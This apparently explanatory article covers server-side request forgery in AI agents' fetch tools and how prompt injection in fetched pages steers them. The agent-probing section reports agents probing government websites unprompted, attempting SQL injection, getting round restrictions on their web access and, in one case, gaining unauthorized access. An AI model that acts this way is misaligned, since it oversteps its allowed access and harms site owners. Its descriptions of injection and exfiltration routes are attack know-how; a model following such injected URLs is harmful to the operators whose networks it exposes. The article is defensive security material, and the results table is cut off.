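# Server-side request forgery and CRLF injection in AI agents that fetch web pages

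## How an AI agent turns text into a web request

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as fetching a web page, and other code carries them out. The agent's fetch tool is the code that requests a URL and returns the content. Fetch tools can have two flaws that web software had long before language models were widely used. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes the tool send a request to a destination that the tool's operator did not intend and that the attacker could not reach directly. In CRLF injection, an attacker puts line-break characters in a value so that the receiver reads part of it as new lines of the message. Agents are a new setting for both flaws because the model supplies the URL and may have taken it from text that a stranger wrote.

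Server-side request forgery and CRLF injection both abuse ordinary steps that an agent takes to turn text into a web request. A harmless request also goes through all of these steps, such as when a user asks an agent to summarize the article at `http://www.example.com/article?lang=en`.

### The tool call

A language model produces text and nothing else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model emits a structured request for one of them, and other code runs it. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which is a formal list of its arguments and their types. For the article, the model's output contains a small block in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

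```
{
  "name": "web_fetch",
  "input": { "url": "http://www.example.com/article?lang=en" }
}
```

This block is a tool call. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives "function calling" as another name for the practice.

The surrounding program reads the block, passes the URL to the fetch tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model answers the user without calling another tool, so a single question can trigger a dozen requests. The model receives the tool's schema and results but not its code, so it cannot inspect what the fetch tool does with a URL or which URLs the tool rejects.

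An AI agent fetches a page only for some requests. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a request to summarize the article at a given URL triggers a fetch, while a general question about good API design gets a direct answer. The URL can come from the user or from the result of an earlier tool call, and that result may be a page that anyone could have written.

### The parts of a URL

The fetch tool receives the URL as a plain string and must split it into its parts. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005) defines the grammar that such tools should follow. The article's URL lacks two optional parts, so the table uses a fuller one, `http://reader@www.example.com:8080/article?lang=en`.

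| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `http` | The protocol to use, which also fixes the rules for the rest |
| User information | `reader` | An optional user name, which ends at the `@` sign |
| Host | `www.example.com` | The machine to contact, as a name or a numeric address |
| Port | `8080` | The numbered entry point on that machine; for `http` the default is 80 |
| Path | `/article` | The resource on that machine |
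| Query | `lang=en` | Further parameters, after the question mark |

A URL can also end in a fragment, a `#` followed by a position within the page. The fetch tool does not send the fragment to the server.

Single characters mark the borders between these parts. The host, together with any user information and port, begins after the double slash and runs to the next slash, question mark or number sign. When one of these characters is part of the data, the URL's writer must replace it with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits that give its byte value. A space becomes `%20`, and the percent sign itself becomes `%25`. Berners-Lee's rules for this percent-encoding say that a program must split the URL into its parts before decoding them, since otherwise it may treat data as a border, and that it must never decode the same string twice.

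### From a name to a connection

The host part of a URL may be an IPv4 address (four numbers from 0 to 255, separated by dots), an IPv6 address in square brackets, or a name such as `www.example.com`. Networks deliver data to numeric addresses, so the fetch tool normally looks up a name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed directory that maps names to addresses. Suppose the lookup returns 192.0.2.10, which is in a block reserved for documentation in IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), the official register of address blocks with special uses.

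Berners-Lee left the lookup method to the operating system, which may consult a local table of names as well as DNS. The name `localhost`, for example, usually resolves to the machine that looks it up. A domain's owner decides which address DNS returns for it, and DNS does not check that the address belongs to the same owner or is on the public internet. A familiar-looking name in a URL is therefore weak evidence of where the connection will go.

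With an address in hand, the fetch tool opens a connection to port 80 at 192.0.2.10.

### The request as lines of text

Over that connection the tool sends a few lines of text and then an empty line:

```
GET /article?lang=en HTTP/1.1
Host: www.example.com
User-Agent: example-fetcher
Accept: text/html

```

*HTTP/1.1* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke) specifies this layout. The first line holds the method (`GET`, a request to read something), the path and query from the URL, and the protocol version, separated by single spaces. The lines below it are headers, each with a name, a colon and a value. The `Host` header repeats the host from the URL, without the user information, because one machine may serve many sites. A server must reject a request that has no `Host` header or more than one.

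The request's first line and each header end with CRLF, a carriage return followed by a line feed (bytes 13 and 10). The request doesn't include a header count or the length of each header, so the server can only use line breaks to separate them. It reads the first line, then reads headers until it reaches an empty line. Many servers also accept a lone line feed as the end of a line, which the standard allows.

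The fetch tool therefore has to keep line breaks out of every value it writes into a request. CRLF injection depends on the fact that the server cannot distinguish a line break the tool wrote on purpose from one that arrived inside a value. A client may also reuse an open connection for several requests in a row, so the server treats any bytes after the end of one request as the beginning of the next.

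If the scheme is `https`, HTTP/1.1 sends the same lines over an encrypted connection, by default to port 443. Encryption protects the lines from eavesdroppers, but it doesn't prevent a bad destination or a stray line break, because the fetch tool encrypts whatever request it has composed.

The server's reply has a similar format, with a status line, headers, an empty line and then the page. The fetch tool extracts the text and returns it to the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the result contains the URL, the document's text and the retrieval time, and a typical 10-kilobyte page is about 2,500 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads). The model then writes its summary, and the user may not see any of the steps in between.

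### Addresses that work only from inside

The same steps work for both public and internal addresses. An internal address is one that only programs on the same machine or network should be able to reach. There are three main kinds of internal address. In the table, the number after the slash is how many leading bits stay fixed, so 127.0.0.0/8 covers every address that starts with 127, nearly 17 million of them.

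| Kind | IPv4 blocks | Where a connection arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8 | On the machine that opened it |
| Private | 192.168.0.0/16, 10.0.0.0/8 and 172.16.0.0/12 | On another machine in the same private network |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16 | On a machine or service on the same network link |

IANA lists all five blocks as not globally reachable, but they differ in how far their traffic can travel. *Special Use IPv4 Addresses* (Cotton and Vegoda, 2010) explains that data sent to a loopback address never leaves the machine. Routers may forward traffic between private addresses within an organization, and unrelated organizations use the same private addresses without coordinating. The IETF, the body that writes internet standards, set the link-local block aside for machines on a single link, and routers do not forward its traffic. IPv6 has counterparts to all three types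 of address.

People who run services on internal addresses often assume that nobody outside can connect to them. A database or administration page that listens only on loopback may therefore not require a password. That assumption fails when a program on the inside makes connections at the request of outsiders.

The most important internal address in a cloud is that of the metadata service. A cloud provider starts many machines from identical disk images, so each new machine has to get its name, network settings and credentials from somewhere else. The provider supplies them at a fixed link-local address. On Amazon Web Services (AWS) this address is 169.254.169.254, which is valid only from the rented machine itself, according to AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance*. Programs request the data over plain HTTP and receive plain text. The top-level listing in AWS's *Use the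 Instance Metadata Service to access instance metadata* includes the host name, network details, public keys and an entry for IAM, the AWS system of access permissions.

Software on the machine uses that last entry to obtain temporary credentials for its role, the set of permissions the operator has given the machine. Until the credentials expire, anyone who copies them can generally act with those permissions. The older of the service's two versions answers a simple `GET` request like the one above, while the newer one requires a token first. AWS accepts both by default. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* warns operators not to expose credentials through services that "make HTTP calls on your behalf", such as HTTP proxies, HTML validators and some XML processors. A fetch tool belongs on that list too, because it makes HTTP calls for someone else.

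### Where the fetch tool runs

The address 127.0.0.1 always refers to the machine using it, and a private address can refer to a different machine on each network. Because the fetch tool opens the connections, the machines an agent can reach depend on where that tool runs, not on where the model runs.

Some vendors, such as Anthropic, run the web fetch tool on their own servers. If nothing blocked it, a request for 127.0.0.1 would reach one of Anthropic's machines. The tool can't reach the customer's internal services, so the risk falls mostly on the vendor.

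In other agents, the developer's application fetches the pages. Anthropic says the "vast majority" of tool-use traffic goes to tools that developers write and run themselves, though it does not count fetch tools separately. On a company server, a fetch tool can try to connect to any internal wiki, database or dashboard that the server can reach. On a rented cloud machine, it can also try the metadata service. On a user's laptop, it can reach the home router, programs that listen on loopback and, while a company VPN is on, perhaps the employer's network.

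Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Anthropic announced MCP in November 2024 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. The application that contains the agent, called the host, retrieves the list of tools and their descriptions from the server. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the host forwards the call to the server, which executes it.

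According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), an MCP server can run on the user's own machine or as a remote service, and a user who installs one may not think much about which kind it is. Anthropic also offers tunnels, released in 2026 as a research preview, which connect Claude to MCP servers inside a private network without exposing those servers to the public internet. With a tunnel, the model runs in the vendor's cloud while the fetch tool runs behind the company's firewall, where it can reach the services that the firewall protects.

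Responsibility for checking the URL is unclear. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) observes that MCP servers often run with direct access to local files, processes and the network, while the protocol implicitly leaves it to the agent to construct safe arguments. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual draft and not an adopted standard, describes the opposite assumption on the server's side, that the arguments come from an authorized host that has already vetted them. The URL goes unchecked if each side relies on the other to check it.

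The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Syed's claim that the specification contains no binding security requirements is therefore too strong. But the page does not define a valid URL, and a person who approves calls all day may not notice one whose host name resolves to an internal address.

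### Instructions inside the page

When the fetch tool returns the article, the model reads the article's text in the same input as the user's request and the tool descriptions. Programs can label the parts, but nothing in the model strictly separates text to obey from text to summarize. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in a page, a file or a tool result, so its author doesn't need access to the agent.

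As a harmless example, a gardening article might contain a line asking any software that reads it to open a second page at `www.example.org`. If the model follows that instruction, it emits a second tool call, and the fetch tool parses the URL, looks up the hostname, connects and sends the request as before. Whoever wrote the article has then chosen where someone else's machine sends a request.

Anthropic restricts its web fetch tool to URLs that have already appeared in the conversation. This prevents an injected instruction from making the model build a new URL that contains private data. As worded, however, the rule also allows URLs from earlier search and fetch results, which would seem to include links supplied by a hostile page. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains. Syed argues that an MCP server must treat every argument as untrusted, even when the call comes from its operator's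 own agent, because anyone who can influence what the model reads can influence the arguments of its tool calls.

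## What server-side request forgery is and what it is not

A page author who gets an agent to open a link carries out server-side request forgery (SSRF) only if the link leads somewhere the author could not go directly. An administration page inside the operator's network is one example, because the agent's fetch tool can reach it and the author cannot. If the link leads to another public article, the author gains little, because anyone could have opened it.

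### The definition

The usual reference is MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws. In MITRE's definition, an "upstream component" passes a URL or something similar to a web server, which fetches the contents without adequately checking that the request will go to the "expected destination". The upstream component is whatever hands over the URL. For a web form that is the visitor's browser, and for an agent it is the model. MITRE's example is a few lines of PHP that read a URL from a visitor's request, fetch it and print the result. A fetch tool with no checks has the same shape:

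```
def web_fetch(url):
    response = http_get(url)
    return response.text
```

A payment program that contacts three known banks has a short list of "expected destinations". An agent's fetch tool is meant to open pages that nobody listed in advance, so its operator usually expects it to open pages anywhere on the public internet but not at internal addresses.

CWE-918 also doesn't specify what the attacker must be unable to do alone, but CWE-441, MITRE's more general entry on unintended proxies, does. Many programs forward requests as a legitimate service. MITRE treats forwarding as a vulnerability only if the program has different access from the requester, the attacker cannot contact the target directly, and the attacker can create a request that the program is not meant to forward.

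Together the two entries give three conditions for SSRF in a fetch tool:

1. Someone other than the operator influences the destination. Partial influence, such as choosing the port or supplying a redirect, can be enough.
2. The tool has network reach or trust that this person lacks. Reach means that it can connect to addresses behind a firewall. Trust means that another service accepts requests because they come from the tool's machine.
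3. No effective check stops the request.

A vulnerability still counts as server-side request forgery (SSRF) when the application has a check against it but the check fails. CIRCL's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes two examples from 2026. NocoDB, a database application, had a filter against SSRF, but four of its notification plugins passed the filter to the HTTP library in the wrong argument, so the library sent the filter's settings as message content and never applied them. Next AI Draw.io, a diagram tool, compared host names with forbidden patterns but did not look up their addresses, so a harmless-looking name that resolved to an internal address got through.

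### The confused deputy

MITRE gives "confused deputy" as another name for CWE-441. The phrase comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the name of the output file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

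The compiler was allowed to access the billing file, but its user was not. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both its user and its operators but no way to specify which to use for a given file.

A fetch tool is in the same position. The model gives it a URL, but the tool's place in the network determines which servers it can reach. Nobody approves that access for each request, and the tool uses it for every URL it receives. To an internal service that trusts the local network, the request is just a connection from a familiar machine.

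Hardy also considered having the compiler refuse certain file names. But the billing file was not the only sensitive one, someone would have to update the list with every new file, and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Operators who try to list forbidden URLs face much the same problems. Hardy adds that the compiler's code was correct when first written and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, a fetch tool that is harmless on an isolated test machine becomes vulnerable when a company moves it, unchanged, to a server that can reach the payroll database.

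### What comes back to the attacker

SSRF does the most direct damage when the attacker can read the response. Logto, a login service in CIRCL's listing, fetched a URL that an administrator supplied and included the response in its reply, so the administrator could read pages on the private network.

In blind SSRF, the program sends the request but the attacker does not see the response. The NocoDB flaw was mostly blind because the response could leak only if the operator had turned on detailed logging. The attacker may still learn something from how the request fails and how long it takes. The table shows what these signs typically mean, though they can vary with the firewall and software library.

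| What the attacker observes | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| An error that the name does not exist | The internal network has no machine of that name |
| An immediate "connection refused" | A machine is there, but nothing listens on that port |
| A long wait and then a timeout | No machine is there, or a firewall discards the traffic |
| An HTTP error such as "not found" | A web server is running at that address |
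| A quick, generic success message | Something answered |

An attacker can map a network without reading any pages by repeating the request with different addresses and ports. This is port scanning, and MITRE lists "cross site port attack" as an alternative name for SSRF. One of MITRE's examples is a toolkit for running language models. The toolkit fetched images from any URL, and attackers used it for port scanning in April 2026. A blind request can also do harm if the internal service restarts a machine or deletes a record whenever it receives a request for a certain URL.

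Whether SSRF in an agent is blind depends on who the attacker is. A hostile user of a company chatbot sees the model's answer, which may quote the internal page. If the fetch fails, the answer may include the fact that the connection timed out, which is as informative as the raw error. An attacker who writes a hostile web page sees neither the answer nor the error, because both go to the agent's user. To read the internal page, that attacker must get the agent to send its contents in another request to a server the attacker controls.

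### The Capital One breach

The best-known SSRF case is the 2019 theft of data from Capital One, a US bank. The attacker, Paige Thompson, was a former Amazon engineer. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), an appeal ruling on her sentence, she used a script to scan millions of public AWS addresses for vulnerable systems.

Capital One ran a web application firewall, which inspects incoming web requests, on a machine rented from AWS. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, explains that a misconfiguration let the intruder trick the firewall into relaying requests to the metadata service. Because the request came from the bank's own machine, the service returned the temporary credentials for the firewall's role. That role had far more permissions than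 a firewall needs, including permission to list and read the files in the bank's storage.

After that, Thompson didn't need the firewall. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes her using the stolen credentials to list the storage folders and copy their contents to a server at her home. According to the Ninth Circuit, she downloaded the personal information of 98 million Americans from Capital One. Across all her targets, she obtained credentials from at least 200 organizations and took data from at least 30. She copied data only where the credentials permitted it, so tighter permissions may have protected some of the organizations whose data she didn't take.

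People disagreed about how much SSRF was to blame. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare quoted by Krebs on Security, faulted AWS for having no built-in protection and noted that Google already required extra identifying information in requests to its metadata service. Amazon replied that the firewall's configuration, not the underlying infrastructure, had caused the intrusion. AWS did accept the SSRF label in a letter that O’Gara (2019) quotes: "we believe a Server-Side Request Forgery was used". In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the senators argued that Amazon knew or should have known of the danger and shared responsibility. A spokesperson in The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* countered that SSRF was one of many steps after the initial access and that other methods could have replaced it.

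That last argument is hard to reconcile with the Krebs account, in which the intruder got the credentials through the relayed request. But the two sides' accounts of the mechanism are compatible. The firewall forwarded a request it should have blocked, the metadata service gave credentials to any program on the machine that requested them, and the role had permission to read too much. Fixing any one of these problems would have prevented or reduced the theft. All three can occur with an agent's fetch tool on a cloud machine, and the tool forwards requests even when configured correctly, because it is built to fetch URLs.

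### Cross-site request forgery

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) has a similar name and also involves a confused deputy, but the deputy is a person's web browser. Suppose someone is logged in to a shop at `shop.example.com` and opens a hostile page on another site. The page can make the browser send the shop a request to place an order, and the browser may attach the cookie that proves the login. If it does, and the shop does not check where the request came from, the shop processes the order as if the customer had placed it.

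A CSRF attack therefore uses a user's login, while an SSRF attack uses a program's position in the network or the trust other machines place in it. MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, which CIRCL reproduces, makes nearly the same distinction. An agent that operates the user's logged-in browser can be vulnerable to both. If a hostile page makes the agent place an order at a shop where the user is logged in, the attack relies on that login, so blocking internal addresses will not prevent it.

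### Prompt injection as a route

Prompt injection is one way for an attacker to influence a request's destination, but the flaw that makes this dangerous is in the fetch tool. MITRE lists prompt injection separately from SSRF, as CWE-1427, and describes one vulnerability in a framework for language-model applications as a chain in which prompt injection leads to SSRF. CVE Find's *CWE-918 Detail* identifies that vulnerability as CVE-2023-32786.

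SSRF and prompt injection can each occur without the other. The image-fetching toolkit took its URLs directly from incoming requests, so the attackers did not have to manipulate a model. In CVE-2024-3095, another of MITRE's examples, a page retriever accepted a public URL and then followed a redirect to a local address. Conversely, an injected instruction to open an internal page does not cause SSRF if the fetch tool refuses the connection, even if the model follows the instruction. Making a model more resistant to injection makes SSRF less likely, but anyone who finds another way to supply a URL can still exploit the flaw.

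### Data exfiltration through a URL

An attacker can also misuse a fetch tool without sending it anywhere private. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) calls this URL-based data exfiltration and introduces a check on links to prevent it. A URL can carry data to the site that receives it, and websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. Suppose an agent has read a user's calendar and then opens this address:

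```
http://www.example.org/log?note=dentist-on-tuesday
```

Whoever runs `www.example.org` can now read the appointment in the site's log. The attacker could have opened this public site at any time, so the harm comes entirely from the data in the URL.

Some researchers nevertheless call this SSRF. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that previews links automatically. They describe such leaks as a confused deputy problem and as "LLM-mediated SSRF". They acknowledge that this differs from the classical flaw because the attacker steers the model's reasoning and does not set the request's parameters directly. The label can still apply, since an "upstream component" in MITRE's sense can be a model that someone has misled.

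When an attacker tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to the attacker's server, the destination makes the attack hard to classify as SSRF. In CWE-441, MITRE requires that the attacker be unable to make the request directly, and attackers can always contact their own servers, though they lack the user's data. "Confused deputy" fits well, because the agent uses its authority to read private data on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. "SSRF" fits only if one reads CWE-918 without CWE-441 and counts every destination the user did not expect.

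A request to a public destination can still be SSRF. MITRE's attack pattern includes requests to external third parties made with the server's identity. If a supplier's public website accepts orders from a company's network address without a password, an outsider who sends the company's fetch tool there is using access the supplier meant only for the company.

A filter that blocks every internal address can stop SSRF against internal services without preventing the calendar leak. SSRF and exfiltration can also occur in one attack, when an agent fetches an internal page (SSRF) and then sends its contents to a public site (exfiltration). This lets the author of a hostile page read the internal response, which they otherwise could not see.

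### A fetch tool on the user's laptop

MITRE's definition refers to a web server, which a laptop usually is not. But if a malicious page leads an agent on the laptop to open the settings page of the user's home router, all three conditions hold: the page's author chose the destination, the laptop can reach the router while the author cannot, and nothing stopped the request. MITRE notes that a closely related flaw in XML parsers can occur in client software, so the word "Server" in SSRF does not necessarily apply to it. It is more useful to take "server" to mean any program that makes requests for someone else.

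The expected destination is harder to define when the agent runs on a laptop. A web developer may ask it to open `http://localhost:8080/` to test a site running on the same machine. The developer could have opened that page in a browser, so no one has gained new access.

### A user with the right to ask

The same reasoning applies when an employee asks a company's agent for an internal wiki page. The request is not SSRF if the employee is allowed to read the page anyway, but it is SSRF if the agent connects with broader access than the employee has and returns a salary list the employee isn't allowed to see.

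Permission to use the tool is different from permission to reach the destination. Several of the flaws in CIRCL's listing required the attacker to have an account. In Logto, the attacker had to be an administrator of a tenant (one customer's area of the service). HyperDX, a monitoring product, let any logged-in team member send a webhook test to internal addresses. Both count as SSRF because managing one's own area of a product doesn't give someone the right to browse the network of whoever hosts it.

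SSRF is harder to detect when an employee is entitled to read a wiki page but a hostile email leads the agent to fetch it. This counts as SSRF because the email's author could not have reached the page. The URL, tool and logged-in user are the same as in a legitimate request. Only the origin of the instruction differs, and the fetch tool receives no record of it, so examining the URL would not reveal the attack. MITRE recommends that an intermediary pass on the identity of whoever initiated a request, but here that would identify the employee, who has access, and the request would succeed.

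### An agent that probes without an attacker

An agent may also try addresses that nobody suggested, perhaps because the page it needs is unavailable. If it tries an internal address, the incident is not an SSRF attack, because no outsider forged the request. The fetch tool still has the weakness described in CWE-918, since it accepted a URL from an upstream component without checking where it led. An incident report should separate the model's behaviour from the tool's weakness, because the behaviour needs its own investigation, while the tool needs the same repair as it would after an attack.

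There is public evidence that agents probe sites unprompted, though it concerns public websites, not internal addresses. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), working with the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, searched the records of urlquery.net, a security service that loads a web page and reports on it. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, they identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They concluded that agents had used the service to get around restrictions on their web access and had tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government site. They linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

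A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported two more attempts, against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada, both of which failed. They found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), agents sent the Department of Education site over 200,000 requests on June 17 while looking for school statistics. One request attempted a basic SQL injection, which places database commands in a value that the site expects to be plain data. The statistics appeared to match a question in a public benchmark for search agents. Transluce did not confidently attribute these two attempts to OpenAI. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities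 While Fetching Public Data* that Australia disclosed a separate incident, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to non-public government information.

The SQL injection attempts are not SSRF, because they exploit how the target handles a request, not who can send it. The use of urlquery.net is closer to SSRF, with the agents in the attacker's role, since they chose the destinations and the service could reach sites that they could not. But urlquery.net exists to load public pages for anyone who submits a URL. It was forwarding the kind of request it is meant to forward, so MITRE's conditions for a vulnerability are not all met. A filter on internal addresses in the agents' own fetch tools would not have prevented this, because urlquery.net is a public site.

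## How an agent is led to an internal address and how often models refuse

An attacker who wants to reach an internal address through an agent has to get that address into code that will open it. The fetch tool can do this, but agent software also makes web requests that the model didn't choose, for example to download an attachment or to find out how to log in to an MCP server. Training the model to refuse unsafe tool calls does not protect those routes, because the model cannot refuse requests made by other code.

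| Route | Who supplies the URL | Can the model refuse the request? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's direct request | The user | Yes |
| Instructions hidden in fetched content | The author of a page, review or file | Yes |
| A tool that downloads images or audio | Usually the user | Yes |
| A URL field in a chat message | Anyone who can send messages to the application | No |
| Login discovery for an MCP server | Whoever runs that server | No |

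### Routes through the model

The simplest way to lead an agent to an internal address is for a chatbot user to type an internal URL and ask for the page. Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages and documents to Markdown (a simple text format), had a flaw that allowed this, recorded as CVE-2025-5276. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* that its web page tool checked only that the URL was not empty. The model received a description of the tool as converting a web page to Markdown, with no mention of off-limits addresses. The developer later restricted the tool to `http` and `https` URLs and added a check for private addresses, but a user commented that this check came from another project and had inherited all of that project's known bypasses.

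Most evidence that instructions hidden in fetched content can lead an agent to an internal address comes from laboratories. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) surveyed attacks in which a model's output triggers an older kind of web vulnerability. They found documented examples of several kinds, including SQL injection and command injection (placing operating-system commands in a value), but had to construct their SSRF scenario by analogy. CVE-2023-32786, which MITRE describes as prompt injection leading to SSRF, records a weakness in a framework but doesn't show that anyone exploited it.

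In one of their documented examples, the security company Snyk hid an instruction in a file in a code repository. A developer's coding assistant that read the file could add a command of the attacker's choice to an ordinary request, and an MCP server on the developer's machine would run it. An outsider could not have contacted that server directly. The flaw was command injection, but an attacker could reach a fetch tool on the same machine in the same way.

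Tools that aren't general web browsers can also make dangerous requests. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, has one tool that creates variations of an image and another that transcribes audio. Both accept a URL for the file and download whatever it points to. *CVE-2026-6604* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists an SSRF flaw in these tools in versions up to 1.0.18 and notes that the vendor did not respond to the report.

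Hermes Codex's *CVE-2026-6604*, an independent analysis, explains why this SSRF is blind. The image tool passes the download on to OpenAI's image service, which rejects anything that is not an image, so the contents of an internal page never reach the attacker. The error message does, and the attacker can use it for port scanning. An error about the image format, for example, means that a server answered. Hermes Codex attributes the attack to prompt injection, but in its example the user asks for a variation of an image and gives an internal URL as the image's location. The model receives that URL and could decline to use it.

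AgentScope had two more SSRF flaws, published on the same day. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one in a shared download function (*CVE-2026-6605*, 2026) and the other in the agent's own code for processing audio (*CVE-2026-6606*, 2026). That code probably handles audio in incoming messages, in which case the download may happen without any tool call.

### Routes around the model

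Many chat applications let a user attach a file by giving its URL. The user's browser sends the URL in a separate field of the message, and the server may download the file before the model runs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an SSRF flaw in the function that downloaded these files in Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents. The function did not check that a URL led to the public internet. If an application accepted messages or conversation histories from outsiders, they could make its server request an internal page or the metadata service. Applications that used only URLs chosen by their developers were safe.

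NVD's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) dates the record of this flaw to February 6. The advisory rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs no account and no action by another user. Version 1.56.0 only partly fixed the flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026), applications that had opted in to local addresses could still expose the metadata service to an attacker who wrote its address in a different notation.

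Pydantic AI downloaded nearly every kind of URL with Google's models, only audio and documents with OpenAI's chat models, and only plain-text documents with Anthropic's models. An operator who changed providers could therefore introduce or remove the vulnerability by accident, for reasons unrelated to how cautious the models were.

Nearly eight months later, on September 30, Barnes (2026) reported the same flaw in the Laravel AI SDK, a toolkit for PHP applications, in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*. Two of the SDK's adapters for common chat interfaces fetched file URLs from the client without checking them. Pydantic AI's adapters for the same two interfaces had also been vulnerable. Laravel fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1. It had no CVE number at the time, so security scanners that rely on those numbers could miss it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8768* (2026) records another SSRF flaw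 in the download code of Vercel's AI library. It was in a function named `validateDownloadUrl`, so the library evidently had an inadequate check.

On this route, the model affects only what the reply reveals. Laravel's toolkit gives the downloaded file to the model as an attachment, so the contents can appear in the reply, though a cautious model might decline to repeat what looks like credentials. By then the server has already sent the request, so declining would not undo its effects, such as a deleted record.

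Connecting to a malicious MCP server can expose an agent before it has used a single tool. Many remote MCP servers require a login through OAuth, a standard by which a user grants one program limited access to another. The MCP client, the part of the host that communicates with the server, first has to discover where to log in:

1. The client connects, and the server turns it away with a header that gives the URL of a metadata document.
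2. The client fetches that document, which lists one or more login servers.
3. The client fetches a second document from a login server, which gives the URLs for the rest of the process.
4. The client contacts those URLs to complete the login.

A malicious server can supply an internal address at any of these steps, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. Some of the later requests use `POST`, which submits data, so they can change things on an internal service as well as read from it. The client may also leak details of an internal service by including error messages in its next request to the malicious server.

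Belt, in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, demonstrated the attack on a test client built with MCP's official Python SDK and found the same gap in the TypeScript SDK's code. The Python SDK checked that the contents of the metadata document matched the server, but only after the client had fetched the document. Belt notes that the MCP specification requires the document to be on the MCP server, so the client could have compared the two hosts before making the request. The attack is blind by default because the response goes to the client, not the malicious server. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme closed Belt's report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking. Belt also describes Claude Desktop and Claude Code as vulnerable because they use these SDKs, but the published demonstration did not include either product.

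A package for the Java framework Spring AI had the same problem. Before version 0.1.9, it followed login URLs without checking whether they were internal, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45609*. The flaw affected only installations that had turned on dynamic client registration, which lets a client sign up automatically with a login server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45609* (2026), an advisory from May 18, names this setting.

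MCP's Python SDK had another route of this kind, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*. An MCP server can publish a schema for a tool's results. When the client checked a result against the schema, it opened any URL that the schema referred to, a request the model had not chosen even if it had chosen the tool. The client could also read local files this way.

### The TicketOracle experiment

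On routes where the model makes the decision, its refusals might count as a defence. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a web application, TicketOracle, to measure how often models refuse, and published the results in August 2026.

TicketOracle answers questions about concerts. The public part has a chat page and a collection of concert data, including reviews that anyone can submit. An administration service on the same machine holds user records and can delete users and events. It listens only on the loopback address, so outsiders cannot connect to it. The model's only tool takes a URL, sends a `GET` request and returns the response, shortened to a fixed length. The tool's code does not check the URL.

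The researchers tested two versions of the model's instructions. The basic version had no rules about URLs. The "hardened" version listed the permitted URL patterns and event identifiers and told the model to refuse everything else. The code did not enforce this list in either version.

They tried five attacks. In the first four, the attacker types into the chat and supplies the exact URL.

- **Port probing:** The agent contacts a port on the loopback address, and the attacker infers from its answer whether a service is listening.
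- **Data leak:** The agent opens an administration page and includes user records in its reply.
- **Unauthorized change:** The agent opens a URL that deletes a user or an event, and its reply confirms the deletion.
- **Blind change:** The agent makes a similar change, but the service returns an empty response.
- **Planted instruction:** The attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user later asks about that concert.

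The researchers tested the seven models through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, using the versions available in April 2026. They made ten attempts for each combination of model and attack, all within one conversation, and the table shows how many succeeded. The results for the four direct attacks come from the basic version, because the hardened instructions blocked all four on every model.

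| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Change | Blind change | Planted, basic | Planted, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
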